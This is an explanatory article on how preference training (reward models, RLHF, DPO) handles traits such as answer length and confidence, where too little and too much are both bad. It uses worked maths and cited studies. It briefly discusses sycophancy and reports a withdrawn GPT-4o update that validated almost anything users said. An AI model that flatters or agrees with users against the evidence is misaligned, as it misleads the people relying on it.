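# Preference training for traits where both too little and too much are bad

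## What is a trait with an interior optimum, and how does preference training work?

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which raters compare two responses to the same prompt and developers adjust the model towards the kind raters prefer. Developers rely on it for qualities that no automatic test can check, such as tone, length and how certain an answer sounds. Many of these qualities have a best amount in the middle, and a response gets worse as it moves away from that amount in either direction.

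Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they get dizzy and can't see when they stand up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. Here are possible answers at three lengths and at three levels of confidence.

| | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "Blood pressure." | Three sentences: blood pressure often drops for a moment on standing, dehydration and some medicines make this worse, and a doctor should look at it if it keeps happening. | Nine hundred words on the circulation, with every rare cause. |
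| Confidence | "It could possibly be blood pressure, but it might be anything and I can't really say." | "This is typically a brief drop in blood pressure, though other conditions can cause it." | "You have orthostatic hypotension." |

The question and the flat diagnosis in the last cell come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) document on how its models should behave. The wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision in August 2026. OpenAI marks the flat diagnosis as a violation and prefers an answer that gives the usual cause, mentions others and explains when to see a doctor.

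A trait is a property that a response can show more or less of, such as length or confidence. The trait score, t, is a number for how much of the trait a response shows, such as its word count or a rating of how certain it sounds. The target, t*, is the best amount for a given prompt and reader. A trait has an interior optimum when t* lies between the extremes, so that quality drops when a response shows either more or less of the trait than t*.

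Factual accuracy has no such peak, because a response with a false statement would nearly always be better without it. Readers sometimes find an answer needlessly exact, but they are objecting to the amount of detail, which is a different trait.

The right length for an answer depends on the question and the reader. Someone doing a crossword needs one word for the capital of France, a child with a school project may want a sentence or two, and an explanation of a tax form can take a page. Instructions to models therefore tend to call for both detail and brevity. For example, the default behaviours in the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec included "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

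The right level of confidence, or assertiveness, depends on the evidence. OpenAI illustrates this with MD5 hashes, the fixed-length codes that a standard program computes from any text. The hash of "hello" appears widely on the web, so a model can recall it and should state it without qualification. Adding even a mild expression of uncertainty, such as "If I remember correctly", is a minor fault. The model has not memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should say it isn't sure and tell the user to run the program. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even after "I believe", and a worse one with no expression of uncertainty.

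OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking alone does not determine when to hedge. If the five outcomes have the invented values 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4, and p is the chance that the model's answer is right, a confident answer is worth 6p − 4 on average and a hedged one 2p − 1. A confident answer is best only when p is above 0.75, and below 0.5 the model does better not to answer. If a confident mistake has a value of −8 instead of −4, perhaps because the question concerns a drug dose, the threshold for a confident answer rises to 0.875. This fits OpenAI's advice to weigh both the degree of uncertainty and the harm a wrong answer could do.

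Agreeableness is also best in moderation. Too much is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user against the evidence, and too little is petty fault-finding. OpenAI asks for a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

### Single-peaked preferences in psychology

Psychologists studied preferences of this shape long before chatbots. Around 1950, Clyde Coombs developed the ideal point model, in which each person has a most preferred position on a scale and chooses whichever option lies closer to it. In *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, Tversky (1992) contrasts money, which everyone wants more of, and pain, which everyone wants less of, with temperature and risk, where people normally prefer an intermediate level but differ about which. Preferences of the second kind are called single-peaked because they are highest at one point and fall steadily on either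 side of it. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies the ideal point model to language models.

Coombs's explanation for the peak, which Tversky quotes, was that "good things satiate" and "bad things escalate". As a trait increases, each further unit adds less benefit and more harm than the last, until the added harm exceeds the added benefit. For example, suppose an answer of x hundred words has usefulness 4√x and tedium x². Usefulness minus tedium is 2 − 0.06 = 1.94 at 25 words, peaks at 4 − 1 = 3 at 100 words, and falls to 6 − 5.06 = 0.94 at 225 words, even though usefulness alone keeps rising.

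Coombs and George Avrunin worked out the theory in *Single-peaked functions and the theory of preference* (1977). According to its abstract (reprinted in *Publications of George Avrunin*), a single peak is inevitable with one component, quite likely with two, and must be contrived with three or more. Responses differ in many ways at once, so assuming a single peak is safest for one trait with the others held fixed.

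Studies of managers offer a human parallel to a chatbot's assertiveness. Ames and Flynn (2007), in *What Breaks a Leader*, collected comments by former coworkers on 168 business students. When coworkers described weaknesses involving assertiveness, 48% of the comments were about too much and 52% about too little. By contrast, 86% of complaints about conscientiousness were about too little. Coworkers mentioned assertiveness less often when describing strengths, and Ames and Flynn compare it to salt in a sauce, which people notice mainly when there is too much or too little.

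In a later study, 213 people rated their most recent manager on a seven-point scale. Managers in the middle third for assertiveness averaged 4.84 for leadership, against 3.65 for the least assertive third and 4.02 for the most assertive. The unassertive managers were rated lower mostly for not getting things done, and the very assertive ones for not getting along with people. The evidence that too little assertiveness hurts is weaker. Among 388 business students, the least assertive third scored no worse than the middle third (5.72 against 5.70), and Ames and Flynn suspect that a competitive business programme contains few timid people. These results are also colleagues' impressions, and a manager's assertiveness means pressing one's own interests, which is broader than sounding sure of a fact. The best level of assertiveness also depends on the situation. *In Search of the Right Touch* (Ames,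 2008) reports that adapting one's assertiveness to the situation, for instance to customers or superiors, predicted perceived effectiveness beyond a manager's average level.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard sequence. The model produces two responses to a prompt, using random sampling so that they differ. A rater, either a person or another model, then picks the better one.

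Some developers show raters more than two responses at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters chose the best of four. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Lambert says in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone trains on pairs labeled only "chosen" and "rejected", however they collect the comparisons.

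The next step turns choices into scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every response has a score r and that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

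Developers fit these scores with a reward model, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, where a is the chosen response and b is the other, they minimize the loss −log σ(r(a) − r(b)). The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Over many pairs, the scores move towards values whose predicted percentages match the raters' choices.

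In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then takes the raters' place. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy and writes π, produces new responses y, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts, is

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E[r(y)] is the average score of the policy's responses. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's responses. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the responses.

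The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. A smaller β allows stronger optimization, though some papers use the inverse convention. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) usually sets β to 0.05 but uses 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, since better reward models are harder to over-optimize. These values are meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards.

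The objective has an exact solution, in which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). If the reference model produces two responses equally often and one has a reward one point higher, the ideal policy produces that one about 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution so that a response's score becomes β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between two responses, and Bradley-Terry then yields a loss for the policy itself:

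L = −log σ(β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b)/π_ref(b))).

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response a up and that of the rejected response b down, with most weight on pairs that the policy's implied scores rank in the wrong order. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* lists Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the open models whose developers report gains from this method.

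Either kind of training can miss the target in two ways. It overshoots when it moves a trait past its target. It overcorrects when it fixes an excess but leaves the model with too little of the trait. Suppose 100 words is the right length for an answer to some prompt. A model that starts at 60 words and finishes training at 180 has overshot. If its developers then penalize length and the answers shrink to 50 words, they have overcorrected. A model with too much of a trait can reach the public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that validated almost anything users said.

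A single comparison can show that a rater prefers the longer of two answers, but not what length the rater would like best. In Lambert's example, a rater compares the answer "Paris." with one that adds how long the city has been the capital and that the Eiffel Tower stands there, and prefers the longer answer. That answer may have been exactly the right length, or the rater may have wanted a whole paragraph, but the label is the same in both cases. Some raters also mark how much better one response is, on scales that run up to "much better", but this measures the difference in quality between the two answers, not how far the preferred one is from the best length. A policy trained on such labels still has to end up at some particular length, which no single label specifies.

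## Can a Bradley-Terry reward say "enough"?

A Bradley-Terry reward can favor a moderate amount of a trait if the reward can be any function of the response. Suppose a 200-word answer scores 0, and 100-word and 300-word answers to the same question each score −1. The model predicts that raters pick the 200-word answer over either of the others 73% of the time, and split evenly between the other two. The logistic formula doesn't restrict how scores vary with length.

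*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition for preferences to fit Bradley-Terry. Each response must have a positive number h such that the odds of choosing a over b are h(a)/h(b). A response's score is r = log h, which may rise with length, fall with it or peak in the middle. With unlimited comparisons, and a reward flexible enough to reproduce the raters' preferences, minimizing the usual loss recovers the correct probability for every pair that raters compare.

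That guarantee can fail in three ways. The reward may be too simple to have a peak, the comparisons may all come from one side of the target, or the raters may want different amounts of the trait. All three are easiest to see from the formula for a single comparison.

### The midpoint rule

Suppose quality falls with the square of the distance from the target, so that the utility of an answer is u(t) = −k(t − t*)². Here t is length in hundreds of words and k sets how sharply quality falls. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of choosing a over b (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) equal u(a) − u(b):

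log-odds = −k(a − t*)² + k(b − t*)² = k(a − b)(2t* − a − b).

Writing m for the midpoint (a + b)/2 turns this into 2k(a − b)(t* − m). If a is the longer answer, then a − b is positive, and raters favour the longer answer exactly when the pair's midpoint lies below the target. With a target of 200 words (t* = 2) and k = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Longer answer | Shorter answer | Midpoint | Log-odds | Chance that raters choose the longer |
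|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 100 words | 125 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 250 words | 100 words | 175 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 250 words | 150 words | 200 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 300 words | 250 words | 275 | −0.75 | 0.32 |

In the second row, the winning answer is 50 words too long, but it wins because the other is 100 words too short. In the first row, both answers are too short, yet raters are just as likely to choose the longer one. So we can't tell from one pair whether the winner has passed the target, even if we know the exact percentage. We can locate the target from many pairs, because raters switch from the longer answer to the shorter one as the midpoint between the two lengths rises past 200 words.

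The rule is exact only if quality drops equally fast on both sides. In the previous section's example, an answer of x hundred words was worth 4√x − x², which peaks at 100 words. A 150-word answer is then worth 2.65 and a 50-word answer 2.58, so raters would choose the longer one about 52% of the time even though the midpoint of the two lengths is on target.

### Rewards that only rise or fall

Suppose the reward is linear in length, r(t) = wt. It predicts log-odds of w(a − b) for every pair, while the raters' true log-odds are 2k(t* − m)(a − b). The constant w therefore has to approximate 2k(t* − m), which changes with the pair's midpoint m and reverses sign when m crosses the target t*.

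Pukdee and colleagues show what the fit does when no available reward matches the data. It minimizes the average KL divergence between the raters' true probabilities and the predicted ones, and each pair counts in proportion to how often raters compare it. When the log-odds are small, this divergence is roughly an eighth of the squared difference between the true and predicted log-odds. The fit therefore approximately minimizes the average of

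(a − b)² · [w − 2k(t* − m)]².

The best w is an average of 2k(t* − m) in which pairs with wide gaps count most. If the gaps are about as wide at every midpoint, and the midpoints average μ, then to first order

w ≈ 2k(t* − μ).

If the target is 200 words and k = 1, pairs centred on 100 words give a slope of +2, so the reward rises with every extra word, however long the answer already is. Pairs centred on 300 words give a slope of −2, so the reward falls with every extra word, at any length. Pairs centred on 200 words give a slope of zero, so length has no effect on the reward, even though the raters care a lot about it.

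We can check the approximation with equal numbers of two comparisons, 100 words against 50 and 150 against 100. Raters choose the longer answer 78% of the time in the first and 68% in the second. The exact fit has a slope of 1.97, against 2 from the formula, and predicts 73% for both pairs, which is a small error. But the same reward predicts that a 400-word answer beats a 200-word one 98% of the time, when raters would choose the longer answer only 2% of the time.

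Real lengths are usually skewed, with a few very long answers. Pairs that include one of these answers have both a wide gap and a high midpoint, so the long answers get extra weight. For two independently drawn answers, the effective centre of the data is the mean length plus half the skewness times the standard deviation. If answers average 100 words with a standard deviation of 50 and a skewness of 1, the effective centre is 125 words and the slope drops from 2 to 1.5, but the reward is still a straight line with no peak.

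A reward model is a neural network, so its reward need not be linear in response length. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward in RLHF as a linear function of an embedding, the list of numbers into which a network converts a prompt and response. Even a reward of this form can peak at an intermediate length. If one entry in the embedding represents length and another represents its square, a weighted sum of the two can rise and then fall.

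In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how reward varies with response length in practice. They trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, then trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. The reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens (words or parts of words), then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly.

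This rules out a strictly linear relationship between length and reward, at least for these models, but it is weak evidence of a learned target. The curve pools answers to different questions, and long answers may differ from short ones in content as well as length. A reward could flatten at 100 tokens because raters had read enough by then, or because the longer answers in the data were worse.

DPO's implied score, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), can be too simple in the same way. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with RLHF, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward but the policy can represent the best policy, DPO finds the best policy and RLHF may miss it. If only the policy is too restricted, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better.

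For length, a policy that can assign any probability to each length can have an implied score that peaks, so DPO would avoid the straight-line problem. If the policy can only multiply the reference probabilities by e^(wt/β), its implied score is wt plus a constant, which is a straight line again. Shi and colleagues prove that the two methods then do equally well, because the reward and the policy have matching limitations. But with limited data, they show that in a constructed task where only a few features of a response affect its reward, a reward model can use this to learn from far fewer comparisons than DPO needs.

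### Comparisons from one side of the target

The obvious fix is to add a squared term, giving r(t) = αt + γt². The predicted log-odds become (a − b)[α + γ(a + b)], which match the true log-odds when α = 2kt* and γ = −k. The fitted reward peaks at t = −α/(2γ).

In principle this works even if every answer is too short. Take the same two comparisons, in which raters choose 100 words over 50 at a rate of 78% and 150 over 100 at a rate of 68%. Dividing the log-odds by the gap in length gives 2.5 and 1.5, so

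α + 1.5γ = 2.5 and α + 2.5γ = 1.5.

The solution is γ = −1 and α = 4, which puts the peak at 200 words, a length that no rater saw. The raters' preference for extra words weakens as answers get longer, and the formula extrapolates that trend to the point where the preference reaches zero.

Such an extrapolation is very sensitive to noise. With 500 comparisons of each pair, the standard error of each percentage is about two points. If the raters chose the longer answer 76% and 70% of the time instead of 78% and 68%, the estimated peak would move to 264 words. At 75% and 71% it would be at 345, and at 73% for both there would be no peak. Pairs on both sides of the target give a much more reliable estimate. If the raters compare 150 words with 100 and 300 with 250, errors of about two points leave the estimate between 191 and 209 words.

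Extrapolation also depends on having the right curve. For the answer worth 4√x − x², a quadratic reward fitted to exact preferences among versions of 25, 50 and 75 words peaks at 88 words instead of 100. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. A squared term is therefore reliable only when the comparisons fall on both sides of the target. A later section covers how to design such training pairs.

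A neural network can fit more shapes than a quadratic can, so its predictions can vary even more outside the range of its data. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) note in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that the data do not directly constrain a preference model there, and that it may approximate human preferences poorly.

Pukdee and colleagues measure this risk with what they call connectivity. For any two rewards the model could learn, they divide how much the rewards differ on the training pairs by how much they differ on the responses that matter later. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. When it is close to zero, two rewards can be nearly the same on the training data but differ greatly elsewhere. In the example above, the straight line and the true curve differ by about five percentage points on the training pairs but make opposite predictions for 400 words against 200.

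Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the difference between the two rewards. A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. When both answers in a pair are shorter than the target, both rewards score the longer one higher, so their accuracy would be identical until someone tested them on answers longer than the target.

Some evidence from real datasets suggests that coverage matters. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons on general instructions. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasize safety, reached accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP, whose connectivity to the test set was at least four times as high, reached 78.4% even though its scores were less widely separated. UltraFeedback's own training data did best,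 at 82.2%. The datasets differ mainly in subject matter and there are only four of them, so the result is only indirect evidence about lengths that no rater has seen.

Extra comparisons on the same side of the ideal can make matters worse for a straight-line reward. Bareilles and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, adding a comparison with a small weight never reduces the score gap between the preferred response and the other one. This property, which they call local pairwise monotonicity, covers only the two responses in the new comparison. Suppose another vote for 150 words over 100 raises the slope w by 0.1 per 100 words. The gap between those two answers grows by 0.05, as it should, but the gap between 400 words and 200 grows by 0.2, in favour of the answer that is far too long.

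The guarantee also allows individual scores to rise or fall. When Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama models with DPO, the score of a chosen response sometimes fell after a training step. So a comparison that favours a longer answer doesn't necessarily make that answer more probable, and it doesn't set a length at which the reward should peak.

### Raters who want different amounts

Suppose the raters no longer share a target: half want 100 words and half want 300, with k = 1 for everyone. When the choice is between 100 and 200 words, the first group chooses 200 words 27% of the time and the second group 95% of the time, for an average of 61%. By symmetry, 200 words also beats 300 words 61% of the time. A reward fitted to these choices therefore peaks at 200 words, even though no rater's target is 200.

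If everyone must get the same length, 200 words is still a sensible choice. Its average utility is −1, while an answer of 100 or 300 words averages −2 because it is perfect for one group but worth −4 to the other. The compromise loses utility only if the developer could have given each group the length it wanted.

The averaged preferences also stop fitting the model that generated them. Averaging the two utility curves gives −(t − 2)² − 1, and a quadratic reward with that shape predicts that 73% of raters choose 200 words over 100, instead of 61%. A flatter curve would match this pair but miss others. In fact no Bradley-Terry reward of any shape fits, as a third length shows. Let the raters also judge an answer of almost zero words, a bare "Yes", and treat its length as zero:

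| Comparison | Group wanting 100 words | Group wanting 300 words | Average | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words over 100 | 27% | 95% | 61% | 1.57 |
| 100 words over 0 | 73% | 99% | 86% | 6.26 |
| 200 words over 0 | 50% | 100% | 75% | 3.00 |

Under Bradley-Terry, the odds in the last row must equal the product of the odds in the rows above, because h(200)/h(0) = h(200)/h(100) × h(100)/h(0). That product is 9.8, so 91% of the raters should choose 200 words over zero, but only 75% do. The mixture violates Bradley-Terry even though each group on its own fits it exactly.

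A larger dataset doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that no Bradley-Terry reward could match. As the data grew, the fitted scores converged on the best available approximation, but the predicted probabilities stayed wrong. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for preferences that did fit the model.

A reward model can handle differences between prompts more easily than differences between raters. The best amount of a trait differs between a crossword clue and a tax question, but the prompt is part of the model's input, so the model can learn a separate reward peak for each. The input normally includes nothing about the rater, so the model has to give an answer one score even when two raters judge it differently.

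The compromise length depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose 70% want 100 words and 30% want 300. If their choices are noisy and the pairs are close in length, the fitted peak is near the average target, 160 words. If everyone reliably picks the answer closer to their target, 70% prefer 100 words to anything longer, and the peak moves to 100 words. How strongly the minority dislikes short answers then has no effect, because each comparison records only which answer a person chose.

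Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested a mixture of this kind in *RLHF and IIA*. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and collected concise answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, looking for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs almost always scored the informative answer higher, and it predicted about 70% of the choices in the test data. A reward model trained on choices among four answers, one concise and three informative, tended to favour the concise one, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

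The cause is an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. In an example from Xu and colleagues, half of people prefer dogs to cats. Adding "feline" to the list shouldn't reduce the share who choose "dog", but a standard choice model with equal scores cuts it from a half to a third. In the Oppenheimer case, three similar answers split 70% of the votes, getting about 23% each. The one concise answer gets 30%, so its score is higher than each of theirs by ln(0.30/0.233) ≈ 0.25.

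Votes about length can split in the same way. Several answers near the best length would share the support of the raters who like that length, while a single outlier would keep all of its supporters. Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced when raters compare only two answers, and suggest converting larger choices into pairs. The result depends on which pairs are recorded. If they show only that the winner beat the other three, the concise answer wins an average of 0.9 comparisons with informative answers per question (0.3 × 3) and loses 0.7, so it still comes out ahead. If the raters rank all four answers, it wins 0.9 and loses 2.1, which restores the 70% majority. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters gave full rankings, whereas those in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* only picked the best of four.

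Another way to handle mixed raters is to replace each response's single score with a list of numbers, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. The smallest version uses two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds of choosing response a over response b are x_a·y_b − y_a·x_b. Setting y = 1 for every response gives x_a − x_b, which is Bradley-Terry. Other values allow cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. With long enough lists, the model can represent any set of pairwise probabilities, including the 61%, 86% and 75% in the table. Zhang and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy in tests on cyclic preferences, where Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing.

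A peaked score ranks every response in a consistent order, so a peak doesn't require a general preference model. Raters who disagree only about the best length don't produce cycles either, if each always picks the answer closer to their own target. The shorter of two answers then wins a majority exactly when more than half of the targets lie below the midpoint between the two lengths, which means the shorter answer is closer to the median target. Majorities therefore rank lengths by their distance from the median. A general preference model might predict the size of each majority better, but it still wouldn't show what either group of raters wants.

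### Giving each rater a target

To serve both groups, a model needs data on which rater made each choice. It can then assign each rater a target, as in Coombs's ideal point model. Chen and colleagues point out that this model, with a logistic function, is Bradley-Terry with a score based on distance from the target. The midpoint formula above is the version with a single trait and squared distance.

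PAL extends the idea to raters with different targets and to responses that vary in many ways at once. In one version, PAL-A, a small network maps each prompt and response to a point in a learned space. Each rater has an ideal point in the same space, and the score falls as the squared distance between the two grows. A second version, PAL-B, lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and measures closeness by the angle between two vectors.

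Learning a separate ideal point for each rater would take a lot of comparisons, so PAL shares information between raters. It learns a few typical ideal points, called prototypes, and represents each rater's ideal point as a weighted average of them. If length were the only trait and the prototypes were 100 and 300 words, a rater with weights of ¾ and ¼ would have an ideal point of 150 words.

Training starts with random prototypes, rater weights and network parameters. For each comparison in a batch, PAL computes the rater's ideal point and its distance from both responses. The loss is larger when the chosen response is further from that point than the rejected one, and PAL adjusts all three sets of values together to reduce it. For a new rater, PAL keeps the network and prototypes fixed and learns only that rater's weights, which takes far fewer comparisons. A product could also ask users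 how much of a trait they want, as a later section discusses.

The peak comes from using distance. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a reimplementation of PAL that instead uses the dot product of the response's vector and the ideal point as the reward. In one dimension with an ideal point of 2, responses at 1, 2 and 3 would score 2, 4 and 6, whereas negative squared distance gives −1, 0 and −1. If the vectors all have a fixed length, as PAL-B requires of its responses, the dot product depends only on the angle and does have a maximum. Without that restriction, the reward can rise without limit.

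PAL's experiments give better evidence that it can model differences between raters than that it can find a middle amount. The closest test of the latter is a simulation in the 2024 preprint, where artificial users had ideal points in a 16-dimensional space and always chose the nearer of two items. Chen and colleagues report that allowing several prototypes instead of one raised accuracy by 7%, but that the extra prototypes hurt performance when there were too few comparisons per user.

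In a test of PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, the majority of users preferred the longer summary and a minority preferred the shorter one. Standard DPO predicted 58.9% of choices by users in its training data and 55.4% of choices by new users, while a version of PAL built on the small language model OPT-350M reached 92.8% and 91.6%, with ten comparisons from each new user. But since each group always wants either longer or shorter summaries, two linear functions of length would be enough to describe their preferences, so the test doesn't show whether PAL can learn that someone wants a summary of about 40 words.

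The gain almost disappeared with people's own judgments of summaries. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. They suspect that the way developers collect preferences removes most of the variety in them. Raters follow strict written criteria, and the developers of the summary dataset kept only raters who agreed with the developers often enough. In a large dataset of image comparisons, different users judged the same pair in 12,487 cases and disagreed in only 701. A model trained on such data would mostly learn the target in the instructions, regardless of what the raters themselves would have liked.

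## Why does training carry a trait past the target?

If the reward rises linearly with length, only the KL penalty stops answers from growing, and they may stop at a length other than the target.

Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers to a prompt, in hundreds of words, are normally distributed with mean μ = 1.5 and standard deviation s = 0.5. The target length is t* = 2, and quality is again −k(t − t*)² with k = 1. If raters compare these answers, the fitted slope is w = 2k(t* − μ) = 1.

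The ideal policy is proportional to the reference model times e^(r/β). With r = wt, the probability of length t is therefore proportional to

exp(−(t − μ)²/2s²) · exp(wt/β).

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of

μ + s²w/β.

This mean grows without limit as β falls. With the peaked reward −k(t − t*)² the policy is also normal, but its mean is

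(βμ + 2ks²t*)/(β + 2ks²),

which is a weighted average of the starting length and the target. A smaller β puts more weight on the target, and the mean never passes it.

| β | Straight-line reward: mean length | Average quality | Peaked reward: mean length | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 150 words | −0.50 | 150 words | −0.50 |
| 1 | 175 | −0.31 | 167 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 200 | −0.25 | 175 | −0.19 |
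| 0.25 | 250 | −0.50 | 183 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | 400 | −4.25 | 192 | −0.05 |

At β = 0.25, the straight-line reward makes answers 50 words too long on average, so they miss the target by as much as they did before training, when they were 50 words too short. At β = 0.1, the mean length is five standard deviations above where it started. Fewer than one in three million of the reference model's answers would be that long, so the raters would almost certainly never have judged one.

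Real answer lengths have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, which makes the problem worse. If the tail thins only exponentially, the mean becomes infinite at some β above zero, and in practice answers would run to the maximum length the developers allow.

### One KL coefficient for many traits

Putting the fitted slope into the formula for the mean shows that training moves it by

(2ks²/β) · (t* − μ).

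Training with the straight-line reward therefore brings the trait exactly to the target only when β = 2ks². The distance to the target cancels out because a more distant target also produces a steeper slope. An answer one standard deviation from the target loses ks² in quality, so the right β is twice that loss.

This loss differs from trait to trait. For length it is 0.25 in the example, so the right β is 0.5. Suppose confidence varies independently of length, and an answer one standard deviation from the best level of confidence loses only 0.05. The right β for confidence is then 0.1. At β = 0.5, length reaches its target but confidence moves only a fifth of the way to its own. At β = 0.1, confidence reaches its target but length overshoots, giving 400-word answers. The right β can also differ between prompts, since answers to a crossword clue vary much less in length than explanations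 of a tax form.

The distance cancels only if the compared answers come from the reference model. If a terser model writes them and they centre on 100 words, the slope is 2 and the right β doubles to 1. If the reference model already averages 200 words, pairs centred on 150 words still give a slope of 1, so training makes its answers too long at every β.

### Why DPO has the same problem

DPO can overshoot in the same way. Its loss for one pair is −log σ(M). The margin M is β times the amount by which the log of the ratio between the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities has increased since the start of training. The loss keeps falling as M grows, from 0.69 at M = 0 to 0.31 at M = 1 and 0.05 at M = 3. It does not depend on the trait score, so a pair of responses with 150 and 100 words has the same loss as a pair with 350 and 300 words if the margins are equal.

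If the policy's implied score is linear in answer length, with slope w, the margin between answers of lengths a and b is w(a − b), and the policy's mean length is again μ + s²w/β. The best w is finite when raters sometimes prefer the shorter answer. If they always prefer the longer one, as can happen in artificial data, a larger w always lowers the loss, so only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how long answers become.

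Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that DPO optimizes a response's advantage relative to the reference model. This can also leave a policy short of the target. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 20 times as likely as the chosen one, and training reduces that ratio to 2.7. With β = 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, although the policy still favours the rejected response.

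Some variants of DPO do stop widening the margin. IPO replaces the logistic loss with (M − 1)², which is lowest at a margin of 1. However, where the mean stops depends on the gap between the paired answers, not on the target. If the answers in every pair differ by 50 words, IPO at β = 1 moves the mean from 150 words to the target of 200. If they differ by 100 words, the same β moves it only to 175.

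*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a cutoff, γ. A pair stops affecting the policy once its margin, measured here as a difference in average log-probability per token, exceeds γ. In one run, 58% of pairs had passed the cutoff by step 400. Raising γ at first improved the model's score on a chat benchmark and then lowered it, so developers have to tune γ much as they tune β.

### Delta learning

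Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on pairs of poor answers can improve a model that already writes better ones. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. We would expect this result if pairs teach a model which direction to move in rather than what level to reach.

Geng and colleagues started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, and trained it with DPO to prefer answers from a model that averaged 45.8 over answers from one that averaged 34.3. Its average rose to 59.3. With answers from a stronger pair of small models, it reached 63.4, about the same as the 63.0 from Tülu 3's original preference data, which relied on much larger models. In a separate test on eight benchmarks, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the chosen answers, which came from weaker models, lowered its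 average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

Developers want a model to become more accurate than its training examples, but for a trait with a target, going beyond the examples is overshoot. A second experiment shows how large the overshoot can be. Geng and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for answers with bold section headings, then trained it on answers with exactly two or three headings.

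| Training | Average number of bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 "preferred" to another 3 | 6.1 |

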